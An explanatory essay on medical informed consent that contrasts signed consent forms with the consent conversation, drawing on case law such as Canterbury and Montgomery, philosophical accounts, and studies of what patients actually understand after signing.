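# Informed consent in medicine: signed form or communicative transaction

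## What informed consent is and what a consent form records

Informed consent is permission for a medical intervention or for participation in research, given by a patient or volunteer who knows what it involves and is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* places it at the core of bioethics today. Without it, a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult, even if the intervention would help the patient and every physician consulted recommends it. Philosophers call consent valid when it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. In hospitals, the usual evidence of consent is a signed form.

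Irene, an invented patient, has gallstones. On the morning of her surgery, a surgeon she has never met brings her a consent form for laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small cuts in the abdomen. He tells her that her gallbladder is coming out, goes through a printed list of risks fairly quickly, and asks whether she is happy to go ahead. She says yes and signs. Forty minutes later, before anyone has given her any drugs, her sister calls to ask what could go wrong, and Irene cannot name a single risk. The operation succeeds. Did she consent to the surgery?

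### The five elements

The usual way to answer is to go down a list. Versions differ in wording, but five items recur. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history and theory of the subject, thought there might be more agreement on these items than on anything else in the literature:

- Capacity, or competence: the patient is able to make this particular decision at this particular time. A person may have it for a simple, low-risk procedure and lack it for a complicated one.
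- Disclosure: the information that the person seeking consent gives, or must give, about the act, its risks and its alternatives.
- Understanding: the patient grasps what the decision involves. The claim that consent is valid only if she understands certain things is the understanding condition.
- Voluntariness: nobody coerces her or otherwise controls her choice.
- The act of consenting: she says yes, signs, or holds out her arm for the needle.

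Irene meets most of these conditions. She has capacity, nobody pressed her, the surgeon disclosed the risks, at least by reading them out, and she said yes. Her understanding is less certain. She may have understood the risks and then forgotten them, but risks she forgot within forty minutes probably played little part in her decision. If all five elements are necessary, she did not give informed consent, and the surgeon operated on her without the permission he needed. Most people would hesitate to say that about a routine operation that she wanted and that went well.

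Faden and Beauchamp accepted the list as an inventory of what institutions ask for but rejected it as a definition of informed consent. They thought its emphasis on disclosure showed the influence of medical custom and malpractice law. A surgeon who needs her own gallbladder removed can give informed consent without being told anything. Capacity is not necessary either, at least in the sense of legal competence, since some legally incompetent people can understand and authorize a procedure. So a patient can give informed consent without meeting every item on the list. The list combines such different kinds of items largely for historical reasons.

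### From Nuremberg to the clinic

Surgeons collected proof of their patients' willingness long before anyone thought patients had a right to decide. Tom O'Shea, in *Historical Perspectives in Medical Ethics*, describes Byzantine physicians who would not operate on the gravely ill Emperor Justin II until he handed them the scalpel, so that nobody could blame them for his death. From the fourteenth century, surgeons used written releases to protect themselves against claims for blood money. As O'Shea points out, these practices do not show that anyone thought it wrong to operate on unwilling patients.

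That idea entered American law through a handful of cases between 1905 and 1914. *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information* recounts the earliest, in which Anna Mohr agreed to surgery on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon decided that her left ear needed surgery more and operated on that one instead. She sued for assault and battery, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that he should have asked her. In the 1914 case, a surgeon had removed a tumour from a woman who had agreed only to an examination. Judge Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to his own body. Such rulings established that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, but not how much she has to know when she gives it.

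The strongest demand for knowledge came from research. In 1947 the judges who had tried Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners drew up the Nuremberg Code. Its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It also sets a strong requirement for what the subject must understand, calling for enough "knowledge and comprehension" to allow "an understanding and enlightened decision". The Code had little early influence. O'Shea quotes Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, as saying that doctors saw it as a good code for barbarians but unnecessary for ordinary physicians. In 1964 the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki asked for consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology".

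In clinical care, the phrase "informed consent" dates from a California appeal of 1957. Martin Salgo had cramps in his legs, and doctors at Stanford injected dye into his aorta under general anaesthetic to look for a blockage. He woke the next morning with both legs paralysed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. A jury awarded him damages, but the appeal court reversed the judgment because of a faulty instruction about negligence. In guidance for the retrial, Judge Absalom Bray wrote in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* that a physician may use some discretion in talking about risk, "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". He did not explain how a doctor should combine discretion with full disclosure. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* (Raper, 2025) traces the wording to a brief from the American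 College of Surgeons, which had joined the case on the side of the surgeon Salgo was suing.

Fifteen years later, a federal court in Washington set a standard for what doctors must tell patients. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with back pain, had a spinal operation in 1959 and ended up partly paralysed. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis at about one per cent but had not disclosed it, on the ground that patients might refuse surgery they needed. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Judge Spottswood Robinson (1972) held that a doctor must disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead, even if doctors do not customarily disclose it.

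Robinson described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice", which sounds like the Nuremberg judges, who had written about comprehension. But he had to decide when a doctor should pay damages, and he focused on the doctor's conduct. In a footnote, he warned that the term "informed consent" is misleading because it suggests that how much the patient understands is decisive. A doctor does his duty by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, fails to grasp it all. The surgeon at Irene's bedside might well pass that test.

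There was a consent form in the Canterbury case too. The patient's mother signed it at the hospital, after the operation was over.

### How the form grew

Written consent spread along with the doctrine of informed consent. Raper notes that in 1957 the American Medical Association published a text for consent to operations which called for "an understanding of what is to be done and of the risks involved", and that the American College of Surgeons, in its first statement on consent, advised its members to get it in writing. Switzerland followed a similar path some decades later. Consent there had been mostly spoken, and both sides often treated a patient's arrival as sufficient consent. According to *A survey on surgeons' perceived quality of the informed consent process*, judges then had to settle disputes without any legislation to guide them, and hospitals gradually adopted formal written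 consent. A consent form records that someone gave permission, and staff can improve that record without changing anything else.

*Improving Risk Documentation in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Agrawal, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a British study of the same operation as Irene's, lists fourteen risks that a consent form for gallbladder removal should mention. They include bleeding, infection, bile duct injury, failure to relieve the symptoms and death. The researchers checked 46 handwritten forms from one hospital and found none that mentioned all fourteen. Bile duct injury appeared on 44 forms, failure to relieve symptoms on two and death on one. The department then introduced a pre-printed form with the full list and tick boxes, and the next 23 forms were all complete.

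The jump from none to all is not very surprising, because the new form came with the risks already printed on it. Surgeons liked it and said it saved time. Some also thought it raised patients' trust, but the researchers gathered these opinions informally. They did not formally assess what patients understood, so we don't know from the study whether the 23 patients with complete forms knew more than the 46 before them, or even whether anyone spoke to those 23 about death. Irene's form also has a printed list of risks, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with it.

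### Two senses of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp argued that people use "informed consent" to mean two different things and often shift between them. One is autonomous authorization, which a patient gives when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. To authorize is to use one's own authority to give another person the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what follows. A patient who only submits to a doctor's orders may not have authorized anything, just as a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not permitted it.

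In the other sense, called effective consent, informed consent is an authorization obtained through procedures that satisfy an institution's rules. The rules may require a witness, a minimum age, a waiting period or a list of disclosures, and any authorization that meets them counts as consent. Health professionals used the phrase "consenting the patient" for the most minimal version, which meant getting a signature.

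Irene gave effective consent that morning, since the hospital's form is complete and signed, but she quite possibly gave no autonomous authorization. If substantial understanding includes some grasp of what might go wrong, she lacked it. Some rules allow much worse. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, whether or not the patient did. "Valid" here means effective under the rules, which leaves the moral question open. Under the statute, even a patient whom nobody had informed could be held to her consent if a reasonable person would have agreed when informed.

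Suppose instead that Irene spent thirty years as a theatre nurse and has watched this operation hundreds of times. She discusses it with the surgeon, tells him to switch to open surgery if he has to, and says that she wants it done today. The hospital requires a witnessed signature, but in the rush nobody fetches a witness. Irene has fully and autonomously authorized the operation, but without the witnessed signature she has not given effective consent. In a starker example from Faden and Beauchamp, a nineteen-year-old donates a kidney to her twin after long thought and careful discussion. The age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, and her parents sue.

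Faden and Beauchamp wanted to keep the rules, since hospitals and courts need something they can check, but to judge them by the benchmark of autonomous authorization. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer patients who have given one, and accepts fewer who have not. This test is sensible but demanding, because somebody has to find out what patients understood and whether they meant to authorize anything. The count of completed forms in the gallbladder study cannot establish either.

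### Record, transaction and state of mind

The two senses are based on three things a person might call Irene's consent: the record, her state of mind, and the exchange between her and the surgeon.

The written record is the easiest thing to rule out as the consent itself. A form can be good evidence of consent, but the consent has to exist apart from it. If a patient's signed form were burned after her operation, she would still have given permission. Mrs Canterbury signed after the operation had taken place, so her signature could not have permitted it.

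The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists define consent psychologically, as a state of acquiescence or an act of will. This fits the thought that consent should express what the patient really wants, but it has awkward results. Suppose Irene decides the night before surgery to go ahead but tells nobody. If a surgeon then operated without asking her, most people would say that he lacked her permission, however willing she was. Or suppose she says a clear yes while secretly hoping that he will cancel. If consent is only a state of mind, he operates without it and cannot know it. The entry observes that medical consent seems to need at least some outward expression, though mental states still affect whether that expression succeeds. Some philosophers therefore hold hybrid views.

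This leaves the consent transaction, in which one party asks for permission and the other gives or refuses it, each recognising what the other is doing. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill defended this view in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They think much of bioethics wrongly treats information as something to be moved from the doctor or a leaflet into the patient's head. On their account, two people carry out consent by communicating, so it has to meet the standards of communication, such as whether the patient could follow what the doctor said and whether he was honest. The patient's understanding still matters, since a woman who thinks she is signing for her breakfast has not agreed to surgery. But the main question is what Irene and the surgeon communicated to each other at the bedside, rather than what she could recite afterwards.

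It is already clear that he asked to take out her gallbladder, and that she understood the request and said yes. But neither the form nor the telephone call with her sister can show whether he explained the risks in words she could understand, or whether she felt able to stop him and ask questions.

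## What a signature proves in law and in hospital practice

Suppose the surgeon had injured Irene's bile duct during her operation. She needed more surgery and is now suing him, saying nobody told her this could happen. He has operated on hundreds of people since and does not remember her, but he has her signed form, with bile duct injury on the printed list of risks.

The form is evidence that someone asked for Irene's consent. It shows that on a certain morning she had in front of her a document naming the operation and listing risks, and that she signed it. It does not show that anyone talked her through the list. *Decision making and consent* (2020), from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, also recommends forms as a way to remind clinicians what to discuss and to record decisions in a standard way. But it adds that filling one in "isn't a substitute for a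 meaningful dialogue".

A case similar to Irene's reached an English court in 2018. Petrena Keane had surgery on her foot for a bunion and a painful nerve, and claimed that her podiatric surgeon, David Tollafield, had not discussed the risk of chronic pain. Clyde & Co's *Consent* (2018), an account by a law firm that acts for defendants, treats the case as a test of how much weight a signed form listing the risks should carry. The judge, as quoted in Mondaq's *Consent*, was not surprised that Tollafield, who had performed more than 3,500 bunion operations, had "limited personal recollection" of the consultations and relied on his clinic notes and standard practice. Tollafield won. When nobody remembers a conversation well, a court has to rely on written records and the surgeon's usual practice, and the evidence for both usually comes from the surgeon's side.

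Even an accurate form may be too vague to settle a dispute over consent. *How to talk to patients about consent*, advice from the MDU, a body that defends doctors, describes a bodybuilder and social media influencer who signed a form listing "scarring" before he had a fatty lump removed. He ended up with a large raised scar that he thought was worse than the lump, and he said nobody had told him how bad the scarring might be.

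### A signature without consent

The leading English case on signatures is *Chatterton v Gerson*, reported in 1981. According to a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, a doctor twice tried and failed to relieve the pain of a patient's hernia scar. After the second attempt, she lost sensation in her right leg and foot. She argued that her consent was invalid because he had not warned her about numbness.

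The patient lost her case. PolyU reports that a patient's consent is real if she has been "informed in broad terms of the nature of the procedure" and agrees, unless the doctor withheld information in bad faith. Mr Justice Bristow thought the standard form, on which a patient declares that a doctor has explained the operation, was a valuable reminder of the need to explain. But the form would be no defence to a claim for trespass to the person if nobody had explained anything, because the patient would have consented in form only.

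The Court of Appeal followed *Chatterton* in *Afshar v Chester* (2002), holding that a surgeon who fails to warn of a risk may be negligent but does not commit a trespass. English law therefore treats Irene's permission separately from the surgeon's duty to warn her. She knew in broad terms what he was going to do, so he had her permission to operate. But he may have breached his duty to take reasonable care to tell her about the risks when he asked for that permission. To win damages for negligence, she would also have to show that the breach caused her harm. In the version of the story where the operation succeeds, she has nothing to sue for, however badly he explained it.

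### What the doctor has to discuss

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish case, the UK Supreme Court set out what a doctor owes a patient besides a form. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, was just over five feet tall, and was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, who considered the risk of a grave injury to the baby very small, did not mention this. She believed that if she raised the subject, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'". The baby's shoulder did get stuck. He was deprived of oxygen during the twelve minutes it took to deliver him, and has cerebral palsy.

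Montgomery had told the obstetrician more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The trial judge decided that this did not oblige the obstetrician to explain the risks, because a patient had to ask about specific ones. This rule is odd for a conversation, since a patient cannot ask specifically about a risk she has never heard of. The UK Supreme Court rejected the rule and held that a patient's expressions of concern matter as well as her questions.

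The court ruled that a doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. Much as in *Canterbury*, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. It is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part from an Australian case in which a woman who was already blind in one eye had asked anxiously about the risks of an operation that could blind the other. A hospital can print a list of the risks that reasonable people want to know about, but the list can hardly cover every individual patient's fears.

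The judges in *Montgomery* commented on consent forms, although the case did not depend on one. They said that a doctor does not do her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that the patient cannot be expected to grasp, still less by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". They allowed a doctor to withhold information if the patient says she does not want to hear about the risks, if an emergency leaves no time to discuss them, or if the information would seriously damage the patient's health. The obstetrician could not rely on the last exception just because she expected her patients to choose a caesarean.

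The judgment did not make clear who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of Neil McCulloch argued before the UK Supreme Court that the courts should decide. He had gone to hospital with chest pains and died of inflammation and fluid around the heart the day after his second discharge. His cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him because he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was not clear. The court held that she had no duty to discuss them, since a responsible body of medical opinion supported her view that they were not a reasonable option.

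The judges explained the rule with an example. Suppose a condition has ten possible treatments, and a doctor thinks four of them are reasonable, a view supported by responsible medical opinion. She must tell the patient about all four, not only the one she prefers, but she may leave out the other six. The judges thought that requiring doctors to mention all ten would put them in an impossible position, because they would have to present options they considered clinically unsuitable.

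That is persuasive on the facts of McCulloch's case, but less so where good doctors disagree, because the rule applies even if other responsible doctors would call each of the six reasonable. Two patients with the same illness could then hear about different treatments depending on which doctor they saw, and both doctors would be within the law. In *Montgomery* the court had objected to similar differences in what patients heard about risk, when these reflected only their doctors' attitudes. *Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the McCulloch ruling, calls it inconsistent with *Montgomery* and warns that it could undo much of that case's progress.

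A gap in the signed form does not necessarily lose the case for the doctor. The UK Supreme Court also discussed the case of a Mrs Duce, who had a hysterectomy in 2008 after signing a form that did not mention pain. Nerve damage left her in permanent pain. Her claim failed because gynaecologists at the time did not know enough about this risk to have a duty to warn of it, and because the trial judge found that she would have had the operation even if warned. Her medical notes recorded that she had insisted on the operation and would not consider other treatments.

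The GMC turns all this into instructions for practising doctors. They must check that patients have understood, be clear about the scope of the consent (the acts it permits), and stay within it except in an emergency. They need not mention every possible complication, but they should usually mention any risk of serious harm, however unlikely. They should also go over the decision again immediately before treatment, particularly if a colleague first discussed it with the patient. This last instruction is meant for doctors like Irene's surgeon, who had never met her. The GMC last updated the guidance in December 2024, when it began to regulate physician associates and anaesthesia associates.

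### Consent without a signature

Most medical consent involves no signature. A patient rolls up her sleeve for a blood test, or says "all right" to a new prescription. Medical Protection's *Consent*, a guide from another organisation that defends doctors, notes that the law very rarely requires written consent, though surgeons usually get it. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to document consent but accepts a form, progress notes or another part of the record.

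Sometimes there is no consent form, even for surgery. *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?* (Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues, 2019) reports that 84.5 per cent of patients interviewed at nine hospitals in southern Italy had been given a written form. We can't tell from the missing forms whether the other patients agreed clearly or not at all.

Research rules in the United States treat consent and its documentation separately. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulations for most publicly funded research on people, an ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study carries minimal risk and the researchers could not practicably do it otherwise. A study of thousands of old medical records might qualify. A different provision lets the board waive only the signature, so researchers must still ask people to take part, and people can still refuse.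 One ground for this waiver is that the signed form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main risk to her is a breach of confidentiality. Signed forms from interviews about illegal drug use, for example, put participants at risk by identifying them.

Since 2019 the Common Rule has also required consent to begin with a concise presentation of the "key information" most likely to help someone see why she might or might not want to take part. A signature on the last page cannot show that the explanation followed this order or served this purpose.

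### When the law presumes consent

Some American states give the signature more weight. Under the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), a signed written consent that meets the state's disclosure requirements raises "a rebuttable presumption of a valid consent", which means a court will assume the consent was valid unless the patient produces evidence that it was not. The signature is valid only if the signer was mentally and physically competent to consent.

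Florida once went further and made the presumption conclusive unless someone had obtained the signature by misrepresenting an important fact. In *Cunningham v. Parikh*, a state appeal court held this unconstitutional, and Florida's Supreme Court then reviewed the ruling. The appeal court's reasoning is hard to fault, because the statute required doctors to explain certain things but stopped a patient who had signed from proving that her doctor had not explained them.

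Texas has a panel that decides which risks doctors must disclose for which procedures. Under *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 74.105* (2003), consent to a listed procedure is effective if it is in writing, states the risks the panel requires, and is signed by the patient and a witness. The presumption in *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 74.106* is narrower than Florida's, because the court presumes only that the doctor met the duty to disclose. It also covers a doctor who disclosed nothing, as long as the panel had listed the procedure as needing no disclosure. These rules make lawsuits more predictable, but the presumption provides no evidence of what happened at the bedside beyond the form itself.

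### What patients think they are signing

Many patients believe the consent form is there to protect the hospital. For *Patients' perceptions of written consent*, Akkad, Jackson and colleagues (2006) surveyed 732 people who had had obstetric or gynaecological surgery. They found that 46 per cent thought the form's main function was to protect the hospital, 68 per cent thought it let doctors take control, and only 41 per cent believed it made their own wishes known.

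Patients in *The consent process*, an interview study, mostly took the same view. One called the form the hospital's "get out of jail free card". In *Consenting of the vulnerable*, a study of 35 people in cancer trials in Mexico, 46 per cent said they had signed to receive free treatment and 29 per cent to release the hospital and doctors from responsibility. Nobody said that the form protected patients' rights, although the questionnaire offered that answer.

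These patients' view has some support in research. Temple Health, an American hospital system, cites research from 2000 which found that consent forms seemed designed to authorize treatment or protect hospitals from liability, rather than to help patients decide. But some patients also conclude that signing takes away their rights, which is false and could hurt them.

The clearest figures on what patients think signing does come from *Knowledge of surgical informed consent and associated factors among patients*, a 2020 survey of 372 obstetric and gynaecological patients in Jimma, Ethiopia. Of these patients, 58 per cent said that signing removed their right to compensation, and 80 per cent said that they could not change their minds afterwards. Not all the answers are reliable. Some 78 per cent agreed that after consent a doctor could depart from the form as he wished, and 92 per cent agreed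 that he could not do so except to save a life. At least 259 patients must have agreed with both statements, so some were probably saying yes to whatever they were asked. That might explain the compensation figure, but not the one about changing their minds, because the mistaken answer to that question was no.

A patient who mistakenly thinks that her signature binds her may say nothing on the trolley even though she wants to stop, and the surgeon will take her silence as continuing permission.

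### What can be said for forms

The best argument for forms is that the alternatives are worse. A form costs almost nothing, is the same for every patient, and can be checked by someone who was not in the room. Without one, settling a dispute would mean weighing the patient's memory against the surgeon's usual practice, and Keane's case suggests how that might turn out. A form can also prevent mistakes. If Anna Mohr had signed a form that said "right ear", someone in the operating theatre might have stopped the surgeon from starting on the left.

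Outsiders can also use forms to push hospitals to improve. The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a standard for rating American hospitals, calls for consent forms written at a sixth-grade reading level or lower and a record of whether an interpreter was used. It also calls for teach-back, in which clinicians ask patients to explain the procedure in their own words and then correct what is missing or wrong. An auditor can check a form's reading level from an office, but it is much harder to find out whether clinicians use teach-back.

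A signature is evidence of a good explanation only if patients are more likely to sign after a good explanation than a bad one. Hospital studies suggest that many patients sign almost regardless of the explanation. In the Italian hospitals Agozzino studied, everyone who received a form signed it, personally or through a delegate. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* (Ferede, Fetene and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 298 women after surgery at another Ethiopian hospital. All of them said they had signed, but only nine said they had read what they signed. Most were emergency patients. Staff had asked 206 of the 298 women for consent immediately before the operation and 19 on the operating table.

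Sometimes a relative signs the consent form instead of the patient. *Perceptions and practices regarding the process of obtaining informed consent* covers 101 surgical patients at one hospital, where relatives signed 86 of the forms. Illiteracy cannot be the main reason, since only 15 of the patients were unable to read and write. Three of the 51 women and 12 of the 50 men signed for themselves. Some of the other patients may well have agreed to their operations out loud, but their forms are evidence only that a relative agreed.

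Printed lists of risks weaken the evidence further. A surgeon who writes "bile duct injury" on a form by hand has at least thought of it that day, whereas the printed words are there whether or not he did. The GMC asks doctors to keep an accurate record of the exchange that led to the decision, and such a record is harder to print in advance. If Irene's notes said "asked how long she'd be off work if we have to switch to open surgery", that line would be better evidence of a conversation than her signature.

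## What patients understand after signing

When Irene's sister rang to ask what could go wrong, she was in effect testing what Irene had understood. Researchers have given longer tests to thousands of people who had agreed to treatment or research. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, so it covers some things Irene never had to think about.

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of trial participants and of parents who had decided for their children. The table gives the average share who understood each point, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

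| What participants understood | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
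| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets, and a placebo is a dummy treatment, such as a sugar pill. Only about half of the participants understood each idea. A quarter did not know that they could leave the trial.

What participants understand after signing varies widely. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested what participants knew, and left out those that only asked whether people felt informed. Correct answers about randomisation ranged from 10 per cent in an Argentine study of rheumatology patients to 96 per cent in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants but only 21 per cent of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary,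 and 7 per cent of the whole sample understood the side effects.

Participants who correctly answer that they can withdraw from a trial may still not feel free to do so. In an American arthritis trial covered by the same review, one participant in ten thought their own doctor would mind if they dropped out.

Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in participants' understanding of any item over thirty years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that their own analysis was too weak to detect a real gain.

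There is less evidence about ordinary surgery. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect surgical patients to understand no more than research participants, and probably less, because researchers usually explain things more carefully than busy clinicians do. That is plausible for risks and alternatives, but Irene's operation involved no placebo or randomisation, so the lowest figures in the table do not apply to her.

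Kurt, Ucar and Atac (2016), in *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention*, questioned 400 patients at a teaching hospital in Ankara on the third day after surgery. Of these, 78 per cent knew the name of their disease but only 25.7 per cent knew the name of their operation. It's easy to read too much into the second figure, because a patient who can say "they took my gallbladder out" but not "laparoscopic cholecystectomy" still understands what was done, which matters more than the name.

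*Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* summarises an American study of 75 people having gallbladder or hernia surgery. Patients scored 50 per cent on a quiz about risks, benefits and alternatives under the hospital's usual consent practice, and 60 per cent after it adopted a computer-based consent system.

### The therapeutic misconception

Some trial participants know they are in a study but think its purpose is to give each of them the best treatment, a mistake called the therapeutic misconception. A woman with cancer might believe her doctor picked the new drug because it suited her case, when a computer assigned it at random. A longer list of side effects wouldn't correct this, because she has misunderstood what the trial is for.

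Researchers usually measure the misconception by asking participants whether they agree with a false statement. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials, in which 29 per cent agreed that the treatment under study "has been proven to be the best treatment" for their cancer and another 40 per cent were unsure. The share free of the misconception is 71 per cent if it includes the unsure, but 31 per cent if it includes only those who knew the statement was false. In the same survey, 64 per cent did not identify that a trial carries risks beyond those of standard treatment.

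Tam and colleagues estimated that 62.4 per cent of participants did not have the misconception, but they defined it as not realising that success is uncertain. That is a slightly different mistake, because a participant can know that a drug might fail and still think her doctor chose it for her. A patient who ticks a box agreeing that the treatment is the best may also be expressing hope rather than belief, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

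*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 4,229 people who had just signed up for START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment. One question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early. One of the wrong answers was "what they think is best for each participant", which is more or less the therapeutic misconception. About four in five people correctly chose a random method like flipping a coin.

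People can have the misconception even when they understand other things well. Tam and colleagues found that people in phase I trials, which mainly test whether a drug is safe and at what dose, were more likely than others to know the risks but also more likely to have the misconception. In a study of 50 American cancer patients that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, everyone knew they were taking part in research, but only 20 per cent understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part added risks.

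### Long forms and hard words

The form itself may be one reason patients understand so little. *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents* examined the forms for four large COVID-19 vaccine trials. They averaged 8,333 words, which would take a typical adult about 35 minutes to read once through. The sections on privacy were much longer than those on risk, averaging 1,866 words compared with 1,074.

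That pattern is not limited to vaccines. *A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* reports that 44 per cent of the words in 21 approved forms concerned participants' rights, and that these passages were harder to read than the description of the trial. Short forms can also be hard to read. *Readability of health research informed consent forms* reports that the median form in a Tanzanian sample was three pages long, but 89 per cent of the forms required more than an eighth-grade reading level.

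Reading levels like these usually come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability formula catches bad legal prose, but it doesn't account for meaning. "Bile may leak from the duct" scores below first grade because it has only six words, each of one syllable. The sentence will help Irene only if she knows what bile is and why a leak would matter.

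Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, tested length and reading level together. They took the real form for a stroke-prevention trial, which had 7,080 words at nearly an eleventh-grade reading level, and wrote two simpler versions of 3,941 and 1,376 words, both below a sixth-grade level. They then randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms and imagine they were patients considering the trial.

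On a 14-question test, readers of the medium form averaged 79.3 per cent, against 65.7 per cent for the original long form and 69.3 per cent for the short one. Readers of the medium form therefore got about two more questions right than readers of the long form. The estimated reading time was 31 minutes for the long form, 17 and a half for the medium and six for the short. Readers of the short form scored no worse than readers of the long one, but more of them wanted to know more about the study's procedures.

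This is good evidence that better writing helps people who must rely on the form alone. But the participants in the experiment weren't ill and couldn't ask questions. In START, where participants were patients and could talk to staff, Grady and colleagues randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. On the question about randomisation, 82 per cent answered correctly with the standard form and 80.2 per cent with the concise one. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the gap was under one percentage point. Total scores and satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

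Two things might explain why the shorter form made no difference. It was not much easier to read, with a grade level of 9.2 instead of 10.3. Also, about half of the clinics said they usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial, so participants who got lost in the form had someone to help them. The result is still useful, since the researchers cut two thirds of the words without any measurable loss of understanding.

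### What helps besides a better form

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviews 54 attempts to improve consent to research, all from randomised trials. Because the trials used different tests, the review compares their results by the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.5 means that the group with the improved consent process scored on average half a standard deviation higher than the other group.

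Improved forms had the largest average effect, 1.73, but it was 2.23 in simulated studies and only 0.57 in real ones, where the confidence interval just included zero. The effect was also much smaller when a staff member was present. Together with the results from START, this suggests that how a form is written matters most when nobody is there to explain it.

Videos and computer presentations did less well, with an average effect of 0.30 and an interval from −0.23 to 0.84. Newer surgical trials are more encouraging. von Hertzberg-Boelch, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *An informational video for informed consent improves patient comprehension*, found a benefit from adding a video to the usual consent process before hip replacement. *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* also reports a benefit, but its design is weaker than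 the word "randomized" in its subtitle suggests. Patients with surgery dates between April and August 2023 saw the video, and later patients did not. The apparent benefit could therefore have come from surgeons' explanations getting worse or the mix of patients changing over time.

Hospitals may also want videos to save doctors' time. *Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery* describes a German trial whose main hypothesis was that video would reduce the time doctors spend on consent. Patients' understanding was a secondary outcome. If a video replaces some of the conversation, patients could lose the chance to ask questions.

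Longer conversations seem to help, though only a few trials have tested them. Nishimura and colleagues give the average effect as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in their main text, both statistically significant. Three of the six interventions improved scores significantly. In the most impressive, cancer patients who had an extra telephone conversation with an oncology nurse scored 83 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not.

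### Teach-back

A conversation can go on for a long time without revealing that the patient is lost. Teach-back is meant to prevent this. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, wrote a script for the same operation as Irene's. It goes like this:

1. The surgeon explains the operation and its risks, benefits and alternatives.
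2. He says that he wants to make sure he explained it well, and asks the patient to tell him in her own words what she understands.
3. He listens, then expands on the key points and corrects specific mistakes.
4. He asks her to explain it again.
5. He clears up anything she still has wrong.
6. He asks whether she consents.

The wording in step 2 matters because it presents the exercise as a check on the surgeon rather than an exam for the patient. The order matters too. Irene's surgeon listed the risks and then immediately asked whether she was happy to go ahead. If he had first asked her to explain the risks, he would have found out what her sister later did, while he could still do something about it.

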